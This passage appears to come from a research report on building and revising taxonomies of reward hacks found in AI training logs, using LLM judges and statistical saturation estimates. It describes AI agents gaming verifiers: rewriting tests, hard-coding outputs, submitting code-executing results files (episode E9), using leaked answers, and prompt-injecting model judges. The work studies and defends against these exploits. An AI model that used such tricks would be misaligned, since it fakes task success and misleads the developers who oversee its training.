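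Comparing attempts seems easy to do with training logs, because algorithms such as GRPO already produce groups of attempts at the same task. TRACE's episodes describe separate scenarios, so comparison might help more when every attempt has the same goal. But the benefit might disappear late in training, when most attempts in a group may use the same exploit. The models got better at naming the kind of hack as the share of honest episodes in a group rose from 25 to 90 percent.

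The models were fairly good at recognising hard-coded outputs and changes to tests, which leave visible traces in the code. They did badly on leaked information and misused tools, because recognising these requires knowing what the task allowed. A count based on the models' labels would therefore make writable tests look more important than exposed answers, even if both flaws were equally common.

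Deshpande and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning. In several of the missed cases, the model took the user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong. Models also tended to excuse an agent that was open about its shortcut. A codebook for automated use should state that neither the user's acceptance nor the agent's disclosure makes an episode honest.

These tests used the leading models of January 2026. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested six other models on a pool of 5,021 items that includes TRACE. The best AUC was 0.962, and the top two models classified about 93 percent of items correctly. Most of the pool came from easier sources, so these scores don't by themselves show rapid progress. On TRACE and MALT, the two sources with long episodes of tool use, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16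 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower.

The same four models classified at least 98 percent of reward-tampering cases correctly, but only 54 to 72 percent of cases where a model had manipulated its environment, for example by changing a timeout. There were at most 43 cases of environment manipulation, so the exact figures for them are uncertain. Most of the models Quan and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones would probably do better. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have judged the Incident-Arena runs, but not TRACE.

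### When two judges agree

Models agree with each other much more when they are told what to look for. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted a shortcut in each of three machine-learning tasks and had seven agents attempt them. In two tasks, the agent could copy answers from related or nearly identical rows of the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could reliably beat 50 percent only by fitting its answers to the public test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged 1,258 runs.

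| Runs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 93.6% | 0.872 |
| Related rows | 96.7% | 0.887 |
| Nearly identical rows | 97.6% | 0.941 |
| Coin-flip labels | 86.4% | 0.521 |
| Standard prompt | 93.0% | 0.857 |
| Prompt with a rule against shortcuts | 94.1% | 0.885 |
| Agent with highest agreement (GPT-5.4) | 97.8% | 0.956 |
| Agent with lowest agreement (Gemini 3 Flash) | 87.2% | 0.740 |

The judges agreed less on the coin-flip task than the overall kappa suggests. GPT-5.4 found hacking in 21.0 percent of runs and Claude in 11.7 percent, because they differed over how far above 50 percent a score had to be before it was suspicious. Hacks were also less common on this task, which partly explains the lower kappa. A numerical threshold in the codebook could reduce the disagreement, though the choice of number would still need to be justified.

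The judges' instructions named the shortcut in each task, and the judges also had each solution's score on a hidden test where the shortcut didn't work. An analyst reading a training log usually has neither. The judges also sorted the hacked runs by mechanism, but the published agreement figures cover only whether a run was hacked.

Prasad and colleagues found that neither judge was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own model family. A third judge from an unrelated family, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4 percent of runs and with Claude on 93.5 percent.

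A comparison with human labels was less reassuring. People labelled 31 runs, chosen to include many difficult ones. In 23 of them, the human label was clear and the two model judges agreed with each other. The human label matched the judges' answer in 18 of those runs and differed in five. Because of how the runs were chosen, this is a poor estimate of overall accuracy, but it shows that agreement between judges isn't enough to establish the right label in hard cases.

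### Shared errors

Two models can agree because they both read the log correctly or because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, so replacing two weak annotators with two strong ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

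*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in grading, where automated judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. Their errors were correlated across vendors and across two kinds of judge, and remained so when the researchers switched to more capable versions. Common training, unstated conventions in the rubrics, or mistakes by the human raters could each explain this, and the study could not separate these causes.

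TRACE gives the most direct evidence on coding reward hacks. The three best models had a kappa of 0.812 with one another. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same model three times, its answers had an average kappa of 0.795. Different models therefore agreed about as much as repeated runs of one model, so a second or third model added little independent judgement.

Suppose two models each miss 30 percent of hacks. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 9 percent and disagree on 42 percent. But if they disagree on only 10 percent, they must both miss the same 25 percent, and a person who reviewed every disagreement would never see those hacks. Adding a third model from a different developer might help, but a majority vote can't recover a hack that all three miss.

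### Who should do what

To discover flaws, it makes sense to have several models from different developers code a large sample, and to keep every code, even those that appear only once. The models should be told to name the file or tool involved, and a program can check that each quotation they give appears in the log. People should also code some random episodes before they see the models' categories, because seeing those categories first can shape what they notice.

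People should decide which codes belong to the same flaw. None of the studies of AutoTraceGT, TRACE or BAITBENCH tested whether a model could make that decision, which requires knowing how the verifier works and what a repair would change. A model can suggest possible causes, but the test by Zheng and colleagues showed that it needs the verifier's code and records as well as the transcript.

Once the codebook is stable, a model can apply it to the whole log. The team should first compare the model's labels with settled human labels on episodes that nobody used to write the definitions. They should do this separately for each category, because a model may be accurate enough to count rewritten tests but not exposed answers. If the model's instructions or version change, the team should repeat the comparison.

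People then need to read a random sample of the episodes on which the models agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Any hacks they find among the episodes that every model labeled honest help the team estimate how many hacks the models missed and see which kinds they miss. The team can then improve the codebook or decide which categories people must continue to code.

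## How do you know when enough episodes have been read?

Analysts usually stop reading when new episodes no longer produce new categories, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. But a run of episodes with nothing new can also mean the remaining flaws are rare. Analysts can use two statistical estimates to gauge roughly how much they have missed, as long as the model producing the episodes stays the same.

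### Saturation in qualitative research

Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea of saturation in 1967. They considered a category saturated when the researcher kept seeing similar instances and learned nothing more about its properties (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017, *Saturation in qualitative research*). Before claiming this, the researcher also had to look for cases as different from one another as possible.

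Many later writers use the term more loosely, for the point at which no new codes appear, which can come much earlier. An analyst who had read several episodes like E1, where the model rewrote a test, would already have the category *writable checker*. But without an episode like E2, where the submitted code altered the comparison, the analyst wouldn't know that the category needs a second repair.

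Researchers often say they have reached saturation but seldom demonstrate it. Saunders and colleagues describe an interview study in which researchers found no new themes after the tenth interview, declared saturation, and then held two more interviews to confirm it. In another study, researchers declared saturation after eight sets of data and recruited two more people to make sure. *Saturation in qualitative research* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, adds that disagreement over the term often leads researchers to leave out how they defined or determined it.

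Saunders and colleagues attribute this unease to the fact that a claim of saturation is a prediction about uncollected data, and the only way to test it is to collect more.

### When AutoTraceGT stops

In AutoTraceGT, Lu and colleagues turn saturation into a rule that a program can apply. After each batch of 30 episodes, the system calculates what share of the changes to its codebook added a new category, and it stops when that share stays below 0.2 for two batches in a row. The paper's main text defines the quantity as a number of categories, but the reported values are fractions, so the experiments must have used the share.

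The researchers report four measures of whether a codebook is settling down:

- The share of changes that add a category falls.
- The share that merge a proposal into an existing category, or confirm a known relationship, rises.
- The number of categories levels off.
- The codebook becomes more similar to its final version.

These four measures are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be. The first two are shares of the same total, so one tends to rise as the other falls. The last must end at perfect similarity because it compares the final codebook with itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the gradual shape of the curve instead. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (2020) makes the related criticism that an analyst can calculate some earlier measures only after coding the whole dataset.

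The threshold of 0.2 is also fairly lenient. In 12 runs on software-engineering logs, the median share of changes that added categories in the last batch before stopping was 0.056, but in one run it was 0.167. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 made GPT-4.1-mini read an average of seven more batches (210 episodes). Lu and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the smallest value that let every dataset finish within a reasonable computing budget.

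With GPT-5-mini, a complete codebook took three to six batches (90 to 180 episodes). An exploit that occurs in 1 percent of episodes has a 40 percent chance of not appearing in 90 episodes and a 16 percent chance of not appearing in 180. The stopping rule can therefore show that the common categories have settled, but it cannot reliably show that the rare ones have been found.

The instruction to merge compatible categories might itself cause fewer new categories to be added as the codebook grows, even if the episodes still contain new behaviour, because there are more existing categories to merge into.

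The merge-first instruction probably doesn't cause most of the decline. In the test without it, the average share of additions barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.129, and the run still met the stopping rule. But this was one model on one dataset, and the run produced 30 percent more categories with almost the same share of additions, so the share is weak evidence of completeness.

A more direct test would be to hold back every episode that contains one known exploit, wait until the codebook stops gaining new categories, and then add those episodes to a later batch. If the system put the exploit into an existing category whose flaws need a different fix, the apparent saturation would be partly a result of the system merging distinct flaws.

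### Ending conditions for a taxonomy

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) propose a longer list of conditions in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each divided into characteristics, and every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For environment flaws, one dimension might be the boundary the exploit crossed, and another who can repair the flaw. Each object would have to be a single link in an exploit path, because a whole path can involve several flaws.

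They list eight objective ending conditions, though a team can't check all of them equally objectively:

| Condition | How a team could check it |
|---|---|
| The researchers have examined all objects or a representative sample | From the sampling record, if the sample was random; otherwise by judgement |
| The last round merged or split no objects | From the log of changes |
| Every characteristic has at least one object | By counting |
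| The last round added no dimensions or characteristics | From the log of changes |
| The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics | From the log of changes |
| No two dimensions are the same | A program can find repeated names; a person must judge whether different names mean the same thing |
| No two characteristics in a dimension are the same | As above, with the help of the repair each one needs |
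| No combination of characteristics appears twice | By program, after settling the two conditions above |

The third condition is a poor fit for a taxonomy of flaws. Nickerson and colleagues would remove a characteristic with no examples, but a developer may want to keep a flaw known from theory even if no model has exploited it yet. The codebook can mark such a flaw as unobserved.

Five further conditions are subjective: the taxonomy should be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Nickerson and colleagues admit that conciseness and robustness can conflict. Comprehensiveness is easier to test than the others, because a team can code a random sample and report how many exploits fall into the residual class.

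Researchers choose which objective conditions to apply, and Nickerson and colleagues used only two in their own worked example. Many researchers don't report their choice. In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed 160 publications that built a taxonomy. Researchers used the method by Nickerson and colleagues in 123 of them, but stated their ending conditions clearly in only 77 of the 160. At least 46 publications therefore used the method without clearly stating when it should end.

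Most of the objective conditions concern the codebook or the last round of changes. A small last round can easily contain nothing new, so a team also needs an estimate of what it hasn't seen.

### How likely is the next exploit to be new?

Suppose an analyst has sorted 400 randomly drawn exploits into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds appeared once and six appeared twice. Statisticians call these counts $f_1$ and $f_2$.

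The chance that the next exploit is of a new kind is approximately

$$\frac{f_1}{N} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\%$$

where $N$ is the number of exploits coded. The statistician I. J. Good published this result for animal species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits the underlying formula to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on German ciphers during the Second World War.

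If the analyst codes one more exploit and the order doesn't matter, the extra exploit is as likely as any other in the sample to be the only one of its kind. About 12 in 400 are, so the extra one has about a 3 percent chance of being new.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 kinds. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 percent. Even at 3 percent, about 300 of another 10,000 exploits from the same source would be of kinds missing from the codebook.

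Good assumed a random sample from a single population. If the analyst chose episodes by suspicion score, the 3 percent applies only to exploits from episodes chosen the same way. A kind of exploit that the detector never flags can't appear in the sample, so it affects neither $f_1$ nor $N$. The team should calculate separate estimates for flagged and unflagged episodes.

### How many kinds are missing?

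A second estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao developed in the 1980s, gives a minimum for the total number of kinds:

$$S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 30 + \frac{144}{12} = 42$$

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) shows how this follows from Good's work. Unseen kinds together account for about 3 percent of exploits. By a related formula, each kind seen once accounts for about $2f_2/(N f_1)$ of exploits, or 0.25 percent here. Unseen kinds are presumably no more common, on average, than kinds seen once, so it would take at least 12 of them to make up the 3 percent.

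The true number may be higher, because some unseen kinds could be much rarer than 0.25 percent. The estimate is close to unbiased only if unseen kinds and kinds seen once are about equally common. It is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of about 33 to 75 kinds by Chao and Colwell's formula. If no kind had appeared exactly twice, the estimate would require dividing by zero, so Chao and Colwell replace the added term with $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ in that case. With 12 kinds seen once, that would raise the total from 42 to 96.

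Their method also predicts how many more exploits the analyst would need to examine. About 420 more should be enough to find 90 percent of the 42 kinds, but finding all 42 would take almost 2,000 more. If only 1.6 percent of episodes contain a hack, as in the earlier sampling example, finding even the first 420 would mean reading about 26,000 random episodes. A team might reasonably stop well before that, as long as it reports the estimate and doesn't describe the taxonomy as complete.

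Exploits in the same episode are not independent draws, so a version of Chao's estimator counts by episode. It uses the number of kinds of exploit found in exactly one episode and the number found in exactly two, and multiplies the term added for unseen kinds by $(T-1)/T$, where $T$ is the number of episodes.

In training logs, even separate episodes may be too similar to count as independent observations. If all 16 attempts at one task use the same exploit, the exploit looks common, although it has appeared in only one task. Counting the tasks in which each kind appears, rather than the episodes, would put this exploit in $f_1$, which better reflects how little the analyst has seen of it.

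### Splitting and merging categories

Both estimates depend on where the codebook draws its boundaries. Here are three ways to code the same 400 exploits:

| Coding decision | Kinds seen | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Chance that the next is new | Estimated minimum number of kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original codebook | 30 | 12 | 6 | 3.0% | 42 |
| Merge six kinds seen once into common kinds | 24 | 6 | 6 | 1.5% | 27 |
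| Split three kinds seen twice into two each | 33 | 18 | 3 | 4.5% | 87 |

An analyst could halve the estimated chance of finding a new kind of flaw, or double the estimated total number of kinds, just by coding the same episodes differently. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about saturation. They say it results directly from coding decisions, so it can't independently measure how good those decisions are.

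The estimates can still be useful, but the team should settle its rule for splitting and merging kinds of flaw before making them. For environment flaws, two cases belong to the same kind if one realistic repair would fix both. The team should also recheck every kind seen only once, because a single misread episode can add a kind that doesn't exist and raise both estimates.

AutoTraceGT gives a further reason not to judge completeness by how soon a system stops. Lu and colleagues compared ways of choosing episodes, and random sampling reached saturation in the fewest batches. Choosing episodes based on the current codebook took longer but left fewer rare categories, and scored about 0.99 on a measure of completeness based on Chao's estimator. That score calls for some caution, because the estimator assumes random sampling and this method doesn't sample randomly.

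### When the model keeps changing

Chao and Colwell's method assumes that each species' chance of detection stays constant across samples. That is plausible for birds surveyed over a short period, but training changes the model that produces the episodes, so a flaw's chance of appearing can change too. In one of the environments Deng and colleagues built, hard-coding was rare early in training but later dominated. A codebook that covers nearly every flaw at an early checkpoint may therefore be incomplete for a later one.

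The estimates remain valid for a random sample from a finished log, because that log no longer changes. But they describe the whole log, and the developer probably cares most about the latest model. Suppose half of the 400 exploits came from an early checkpoint and half from a late one, and that two of the 12 kinds seen once came from the early checkpoint and ten from the late one. The chance that the next exploit is new to the codebook is then about 1 percent at the early checkpoint and 5 percent at the late one. The pooled estimate of 3 percent understates how often the model was still producing unfamiliar exploits at the end.

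AutoTraceGT's results don't address this problem, because Lu and colleagues drew random batches from fixed benchmark logs. For a training log, it would help to also plot the number of new categories in training order, since a late rise could mean the model had learned something new.

The team should also make a separate estimate for each family of environments, such as bug fixing or web browsing. Tasks in a family often share tools and a verifier, so studying one family closely teaches the team little about another with a different verifier.

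Some changes should restart the count. A new model may find exploits that the old one couldn't, and a new tool can make new exploits possible. Repairing a flaw can also shift training towards an exploit that used to be rare. The existing categories stay in the codebook, but $N$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ go back to zero for the affected environments.

After a restart, the simplest check is to freeze the codebook and code a fresh random sample of exploits. If 100 exploits include no new kind, then by the $3/p$ rule the chance that the next exploit is a new kind is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 exploits with no new kind. If a family has only 15 fresh exploits and none is a new kind, the chance for that family could still be almost 20 percent, so the team should report that it has too little data on the family to claim saturation.

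## How should a scheme change when a new kind of exploit appears?

BenchShield's annotators left 43 percent of enabling conditions unclassified. These conditions come from about 180 exploit paths, and only some of these point to a new category. In general, a team should add a category when several unclassified exploits share a flaw that none of the listed repairs would fix, and then re-code the older episodes that the change affects.

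### Reading the residual class

Zheng and colleagues left a condition unclassified when no repair to any of the defined classes would have broken the causal chain, so researchers can use the notes on unclassified conditions to find what the scheme lacked.

About 90 of the unclassified paths, or half, relied on something the verifier never acted on. They don't need a new category, because there was no working flaw. If the team records them as failed attempts and sets them aside, roughly 27 percent of the remaining paths are unclassified. In about 36 paths, a fifth of the original unclassified group, the verifier ran the model's code while loading a submitted file. Adding a class for these would lower the unclassified share to about 16 percent.

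To find a pattern in the residual class, an analyst can write a one-line repair for each case and sort the cases by repair. Cases with the same repair form a candidate category, even if the exploits look different. This only works if the original memo recorded what in the environment seemed to allow the exploit.

It also helps to record why a case has no label. *ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a system that sorts software repositories into a hierarchy it builds itself. The system treats the lack of a suitable category as a gap in coverage, and its classifier's uncertainty about a choice as a sign that the definitions are unclear. A codebook of flaws could likewise have separate labels for "nothing fits", "two categories fit" and "the log lacks the evidence", since only the first suggests a missing category.

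A scheme that depends on fixed detection rules may have no residual class, because an exploit that triggers no rule is never flagged for classification. Thaman found that automatic labels matched manual judgement in 94 percent of flagged cases, but warned that the rules may miss new exploits by future models.

A public collection of user reports has a residual label almost the same size as BenchShield's. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 1,555 of them (43.1 percent) "other misalignment". These are unverified reports from sources such as GitHub and Hacker News, not training logs, and most include no verifier that an analyst could check for flaws.

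The two percentages also measure different things. A report can have several labels, so one marked "other misalignment" may also have a more specific label. The 13 categories on the site total 4,902 labels, of which 3,347 are specific. If those are all the labels, at least 260 reports have no specific one, and the share of such reports could be anywhere from 7 to 43 percent. To show how much a scheme fails to cover, a team should count the cases that have only the residual label.

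The collection's broad scope probably contributes to the problem. A LessWrong post with the same title calls all the incidents reward hacking, including cases where an agent overrode a user's permissions to finish a task, but the classifier applied its own "reward hacking" label to only 217 reports, or 6 percent.

### E9: a new category, a subtype or a wider definition?

Suppose the developer in the running example has fixed the flaw behind E2 by running the model's program in a separate process. The program now saves its results to a file, which the verifier loads and compares with the expected results. A new exploit appears in the next training run:

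| Episode | Evidence in the log | Open code | Memo | Did the exploit obtain the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E9 | Step 16: the model submits a results file that runs code when loaded; the verifier loads it and reports that every test passed | Submits data file that runs code | The test files are unchanged. The file format allows code, so the model's code ran inside the verifier and replaced the comparison. | Yes |

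The codebook's *writable checker* category has two subtypes: (a) the model can edit the tests or tools, and (b) the model's code can alter the comparison while the tests run. E9 fits the literal wording of (b), so an annotator could easily put it there without noticing anything new.

Under the repair test, E9 should have its own subtype, because a developer can realistically fix either its flaw or E2's and leave the other. The full repair for E2 was to separate the two programs and make the verifier accept only plain data, and the second step would have stopped E9. This developer only separated the programs, which stopped E2 but left E9 possible. Changing only the file format would have stopped E9 but not E2. The new subtype should be (c) the verifier runs code contained in a submitted data file, and the definition of (b) needs an exclusion that sends such cases to (c).

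A wider definition would have been enough if developers' usual fix for (b) also stopped E9. A new top-level category would make sense if E9 crossed a boundary that the codebook doesn't cover, but it crosses a familiar one, since the model changed something the verifier relied on. Zheng and colleagues match the same pattern to their handoff dimension, which covers unauthorised material that gets into the grading. That is also defensible, and a team that found many exploits hidden inside permitted submissions might want such a category.

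To confirm the flaw, the team can save the same results as plain text and grade them again. If the results are wrong and no longer earn the reward, the flaw was in how the verifier loaded the file.

*ATLAS* has a useful rule for choosing between small and large changes. It first adds a category, then changes definitions, and finally replaces the basis on which it divides the items. It moves to the next step only if the last one didn't reduce the share of unclassified items, and it takes the final step only if that share is at least half. Under this rule, BenchShield's 43 percent would lead to more categories rather than new dimensions. The cut-off of one half was a design choice for sorting repositories, so it is only a rough guide for flaws.

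### A procedure for revising the codebook

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) describe one of the clearer revision procedures, although they classify ordinary failures rather than exploits. They built a codebook from 397 failures described in research papers, then applied it to 1,196 from GitHub. They split a type when similar-looking failures had different causes, diagnostic signals or remedies. They added a new type only when several GitHub records showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. After every change, they reviewed the records they had already coded.

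They stopped revising when that check found no more recurring mechanisms that lacked a type. The frozen codebook had 65 types, and 68 of 69 failures from later papers fitted one of them. This is encouraging, but the 69 failures came from only 12 papers. The codebook also has general types for cases where the evidence supports nothing more specific, so a failure can fit a type that doesn't explain it. One general type held 6.4 percent of the GitHub records.

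A team that classifies environment flaws could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. **Give each category a permanent identifier.** Li and colleagues use codes such as AF05 for tool misuse. With an identifier, the team can rename a category without losing track of its old labels. If a split narrows a category, both parts need new identifiers, because the old one still refers to the undivided category.
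2. **Number the versions.** Every label should include the version of the codebook that the annotator used, and the team should keep the old definitions.
3. **Log each addition, merge and split.** AutoTraceGT does this automatically. For flaws, the log should also list the episodes that prompted the change and the old labels that someone must check again.
4. **Set a threshold for promotion.** A candidate might enter the codebook once it has appeared in three different tasks. The developer shouldn't wait for the threshold to repair a confirmed flaw, since it only governs the codebook.
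5. **Re-code what the change affects.** After a merge, a program can combine the old labels. After a split, someone has to reread the episodes in the old category. After an addition, someone has to reread the residual class and the categories nearest to the new one.
6. **Keep a fixed reference set.** Annotators re-code the same 100 or so episodes for each version without seeing the earlier labels. If labels change in a category whose definition did not, the annotators have changed how they read it.
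7. **Freeze each version before using it.** *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) stopped revising its codebook before four of its authors labelled 384 failures, so that the agreement figures would be interpretable.

The threshold of three tasks and the set of 100 episodes are suggestions, and a team with few hacked episodes might choose lower numbers. *Regression Accumulation* dropped candidate codes that were too rare to support stable rules, but a team looking for flaws should keep such codes on a list.

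*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) allows a revision to the written labelling rules only if a review of the documents finds a recurring problem in the rules that better wording could fix. It records other errors without changing the rules, even where a change would reproduce the existing labels. For a flaw codebook, this would rule out rewriting a definition because one annotator misread an episode.

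A rise in agreement after a revision is weak evidence that the new wording is better. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified scoring rubrics without access to human labels. The model judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. The team should therefore check the revised labels against replays of the exploits where possible.

### How a split can create a false trend

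Suppose that before E9, annotators had been putting exploits that ran code on loading under subtype (b). The team splits the subtype just before it codes the third of three training runs. It reads the same number of random episodes from each run:

| Run | Codebook version | (b) as first labelled | (c) as first labelled | (b) after re-coding | (c) after re-coding | (b) and (c) together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
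| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 62 | 0 | 44 | 18 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 48 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 64 |

With the original labels, subtype (b) falls by 20 percent between the first run and the third, and a new exploit seems to appear. After re-coding, (b) rises by 20 percent and (c) falls by the same proportion. A developer who trusted the original labels might conclude that a repair had worked when the flaw was causing more trouble.

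To correct the table, someone has to reread the 122 exploits from the first two runs. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 22 minutes per episode, and at that rate the rereading would take about 45 hours. It should take less if the first annotators saved quotations and step numbers. A team without the time could re-code a random sample to estimate the split, or mark a break in the chart and not compare results across it.

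### Stable categories with changeable subtypes

The last column of the table needs no re-coding, because the split happened inside one top-level category. The main practical argument for two levels is that the team can revise subtypes as often as it needs to and still compare the top-level totals.

*ATLAS* borrows an idea from biology, where kingdoms change much less often than species. Its upper levels use properties that are unlikely to change, such as the type of software a repository contains, and its lower levels cover details that change more often. For flaws, the boundary that an exploit crosses is probably stable enough for the upper level.

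*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar system, AdaMAST, which derives failure codes from an agent's logs and sorts them under three fixed headings according to the remedy: repairing the software around the agents, changing an agent's role, or supplying knowledge about the task. The codes can change as the agent system changes. Across six domains, any two sets of codes shared on average only 14 percent of their combined codes, so fixing the codes as well as the headings would not have worked.

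The evidence that the headings themselves help is weak. Agents given the full taxonomy as feedback scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one question-answering benchmark and 1.7 points higher on another than agents given a flat list of codes, but the comparison used three random seeds and neither difference was statistically conclusive. It also measured agents' performance on those benchmarks, which is a different task from diagnosing environment flaws.

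A flat list is quicker to set up, and nobody has to decide which heading a strange new exploit belongs under. With fixed headings, an annotator may force E9 into the nearest one and never record that it was unusual. Including a residual label in each top-level category, as well as one for the whole codebook, reduces that risk.

A flat list is probably enough for a single training run with a dozen kinds of flaw. A team that wants to compare runs over months should use a few top-level categories, drawn as far as possible from its own logs. It should change them only when many cases remain unclassified after it has added the obvious subtypes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose early taxonomy left out the failures that dominated its logs, although public taxonomies covered related ones. The third revision came from annotating the project's own records.

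### Criteria drift

Annotators may change what they mean by a codebook's categories even when nobody edits the codebook. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine experienced developers who graded the named entities a language model extracted from tweets in order to build automatic checks. The researchers call this criteria drift and saw it take two forms.

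Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how common such outputs were, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

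Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more practice, though this is possible because the sessions were short and the sample was small. They reason that participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. They suggest that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change, and in reinforcement learning the outputs change constantly.

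An annotator's standard for what counts as a reward hack could easily drift during coding. The annotator might at first code every opening of an answer file as an exploit, then see many models open the file and ignore it, and start counting only the cases where the model used the answers. The early labels would then contain more exploits than the late ones. If the annotator had read the episodes in training order, hacking would appear to decline as training went on. Shuffling the episodes before coding prevents drift from lining up with training time, and re-coding the earliest batch shows how far the annotator's standard has moved.

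Later work suggests that changes to people's criteria are not always refinements. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some themes became less common once experts and lay users saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models also tended to base criteria on the outputs they were given. The paper therefore raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to particular examples. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers grew more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes confused one criterion with another.

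An annotator's later label for an episode isn't necessarily better than the earlier one. If the two differ, someone should recheck the evidence, and replay the exploit if possible, before overwriting the earlier label.

### Translating another team's categories

Another team may already have named a pattern that looks new. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for flaws, and eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents. One class covers evaluators that parse or execute data the agent controls. Both E9 and the pattern missing from BenchShield's list of conditions would have fitted that class.

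Zheng and colleagues translated BenchJack's findings into BenchShield's dimensions so that they could compare the two tools. They found that they couldn't simply match the names of the classes:

| BenchJack class | Possible BenchShield dimensions |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Observation, authority, handoff, reward source, or release and reset; sometimes none |
| Answers shipped with the test | Observation; sometimes also meaning |
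| Code execution in the evaluator | Handoff, then authority; sometimes also reward source |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | Handoff and meaning; sometimes authority |
| Weak string matching | Meaning; sometimes failure handling |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | Failure handling and meaning; sometimes handoff or reward source |
| Trusting untrusted output | Handoff, then reward source; authority; sometimes failure handling |
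| Excessive permissions | Observation, authority, release and reset, or meaning; sometimes none |

They therefore translated each finding separately, by tracing the path from what the agent could reach to how it could affect the score. Most findings had no counterpart, because they identified a general weakness without a concrete path to the reward. Root access, for instance, isn't a broken boundary in BenchShield's scheme unless the agent can use it to reach something protected. Findings also had no counterpart if the task explicitly allowed the behaviour. No findings from one of the eight classes could be translated, and 78 percent of the translated findings fell into three dimensions.

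These results partly reflect the design of the comparison. Zheng and colleagues turned off BenchJack's exploit-building stage, which might have supplied some of the missing paths. They also compared BenchJack with their own tool, although they fixed the translation rules before scoring either one and had the translator work blind.

The same problem would arise if a company wanted to combine its flaw counts with another company's. It would need the evidence behind each label, because category names alone can't show which of five dimensions an isolation failure belongs to. Findings without a counterpart should stay in the data under their original names, since some may turn out to be new categories.

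### A proposed test with withheld exploits

A team could test its revision procedure by hiding some kinds of exploit from its analysts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a suitable testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable verifier, and djinn also includes a secure verifier for comparison. EleutherAI built djinn to study how models learn to hack, and in one experiment it trained models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

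We propose testing analysts with the same division of exploits. They would start with a codebook covering 13 kinds and receive unlabelled episodes containing all 26. The test would record how many withheld kinds they proposed as new categories, how many they placed in existing ones, and how many episodes they had to read. Zhong and colleagues have shown that analysts using Hodoscope can rediscover known exploits under blind conditions, but this test would also measure whether the codebook changed correctly afterwards.

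The sample would have to be large enough for the withheld kinds to reach the promotion threshold. If all 26 kinds were equally common and every episode came from a different problem, 100 hacked episodes would include nearly every kind, but about a quarter of the withheld kinds would appear fewer than three times and remain on the candidate list. With 200 hacked episodes, that share would fall below 2 percent.

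Before the test, someone who knows the verifiers should work out which of the 26 kinds share a repair, because analysts would be right to merge those. The answer key would also need checking, because EleutherAI warns that a submission can pass the exploitable verifier and fail the secure one without using the intended exploit. This can happen when a genuine attempt has a bug that weak tests miss, and an analyst who reported the weak tests would then have found a real flaw.

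Getting natural training logs may be the hardest part. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, so a first version of the test would probably need models prompted or fine-tuned to hack. The problem descriptions also contain hints about the exploits, which could make the withheld kinds easier to recognise than in a production log.
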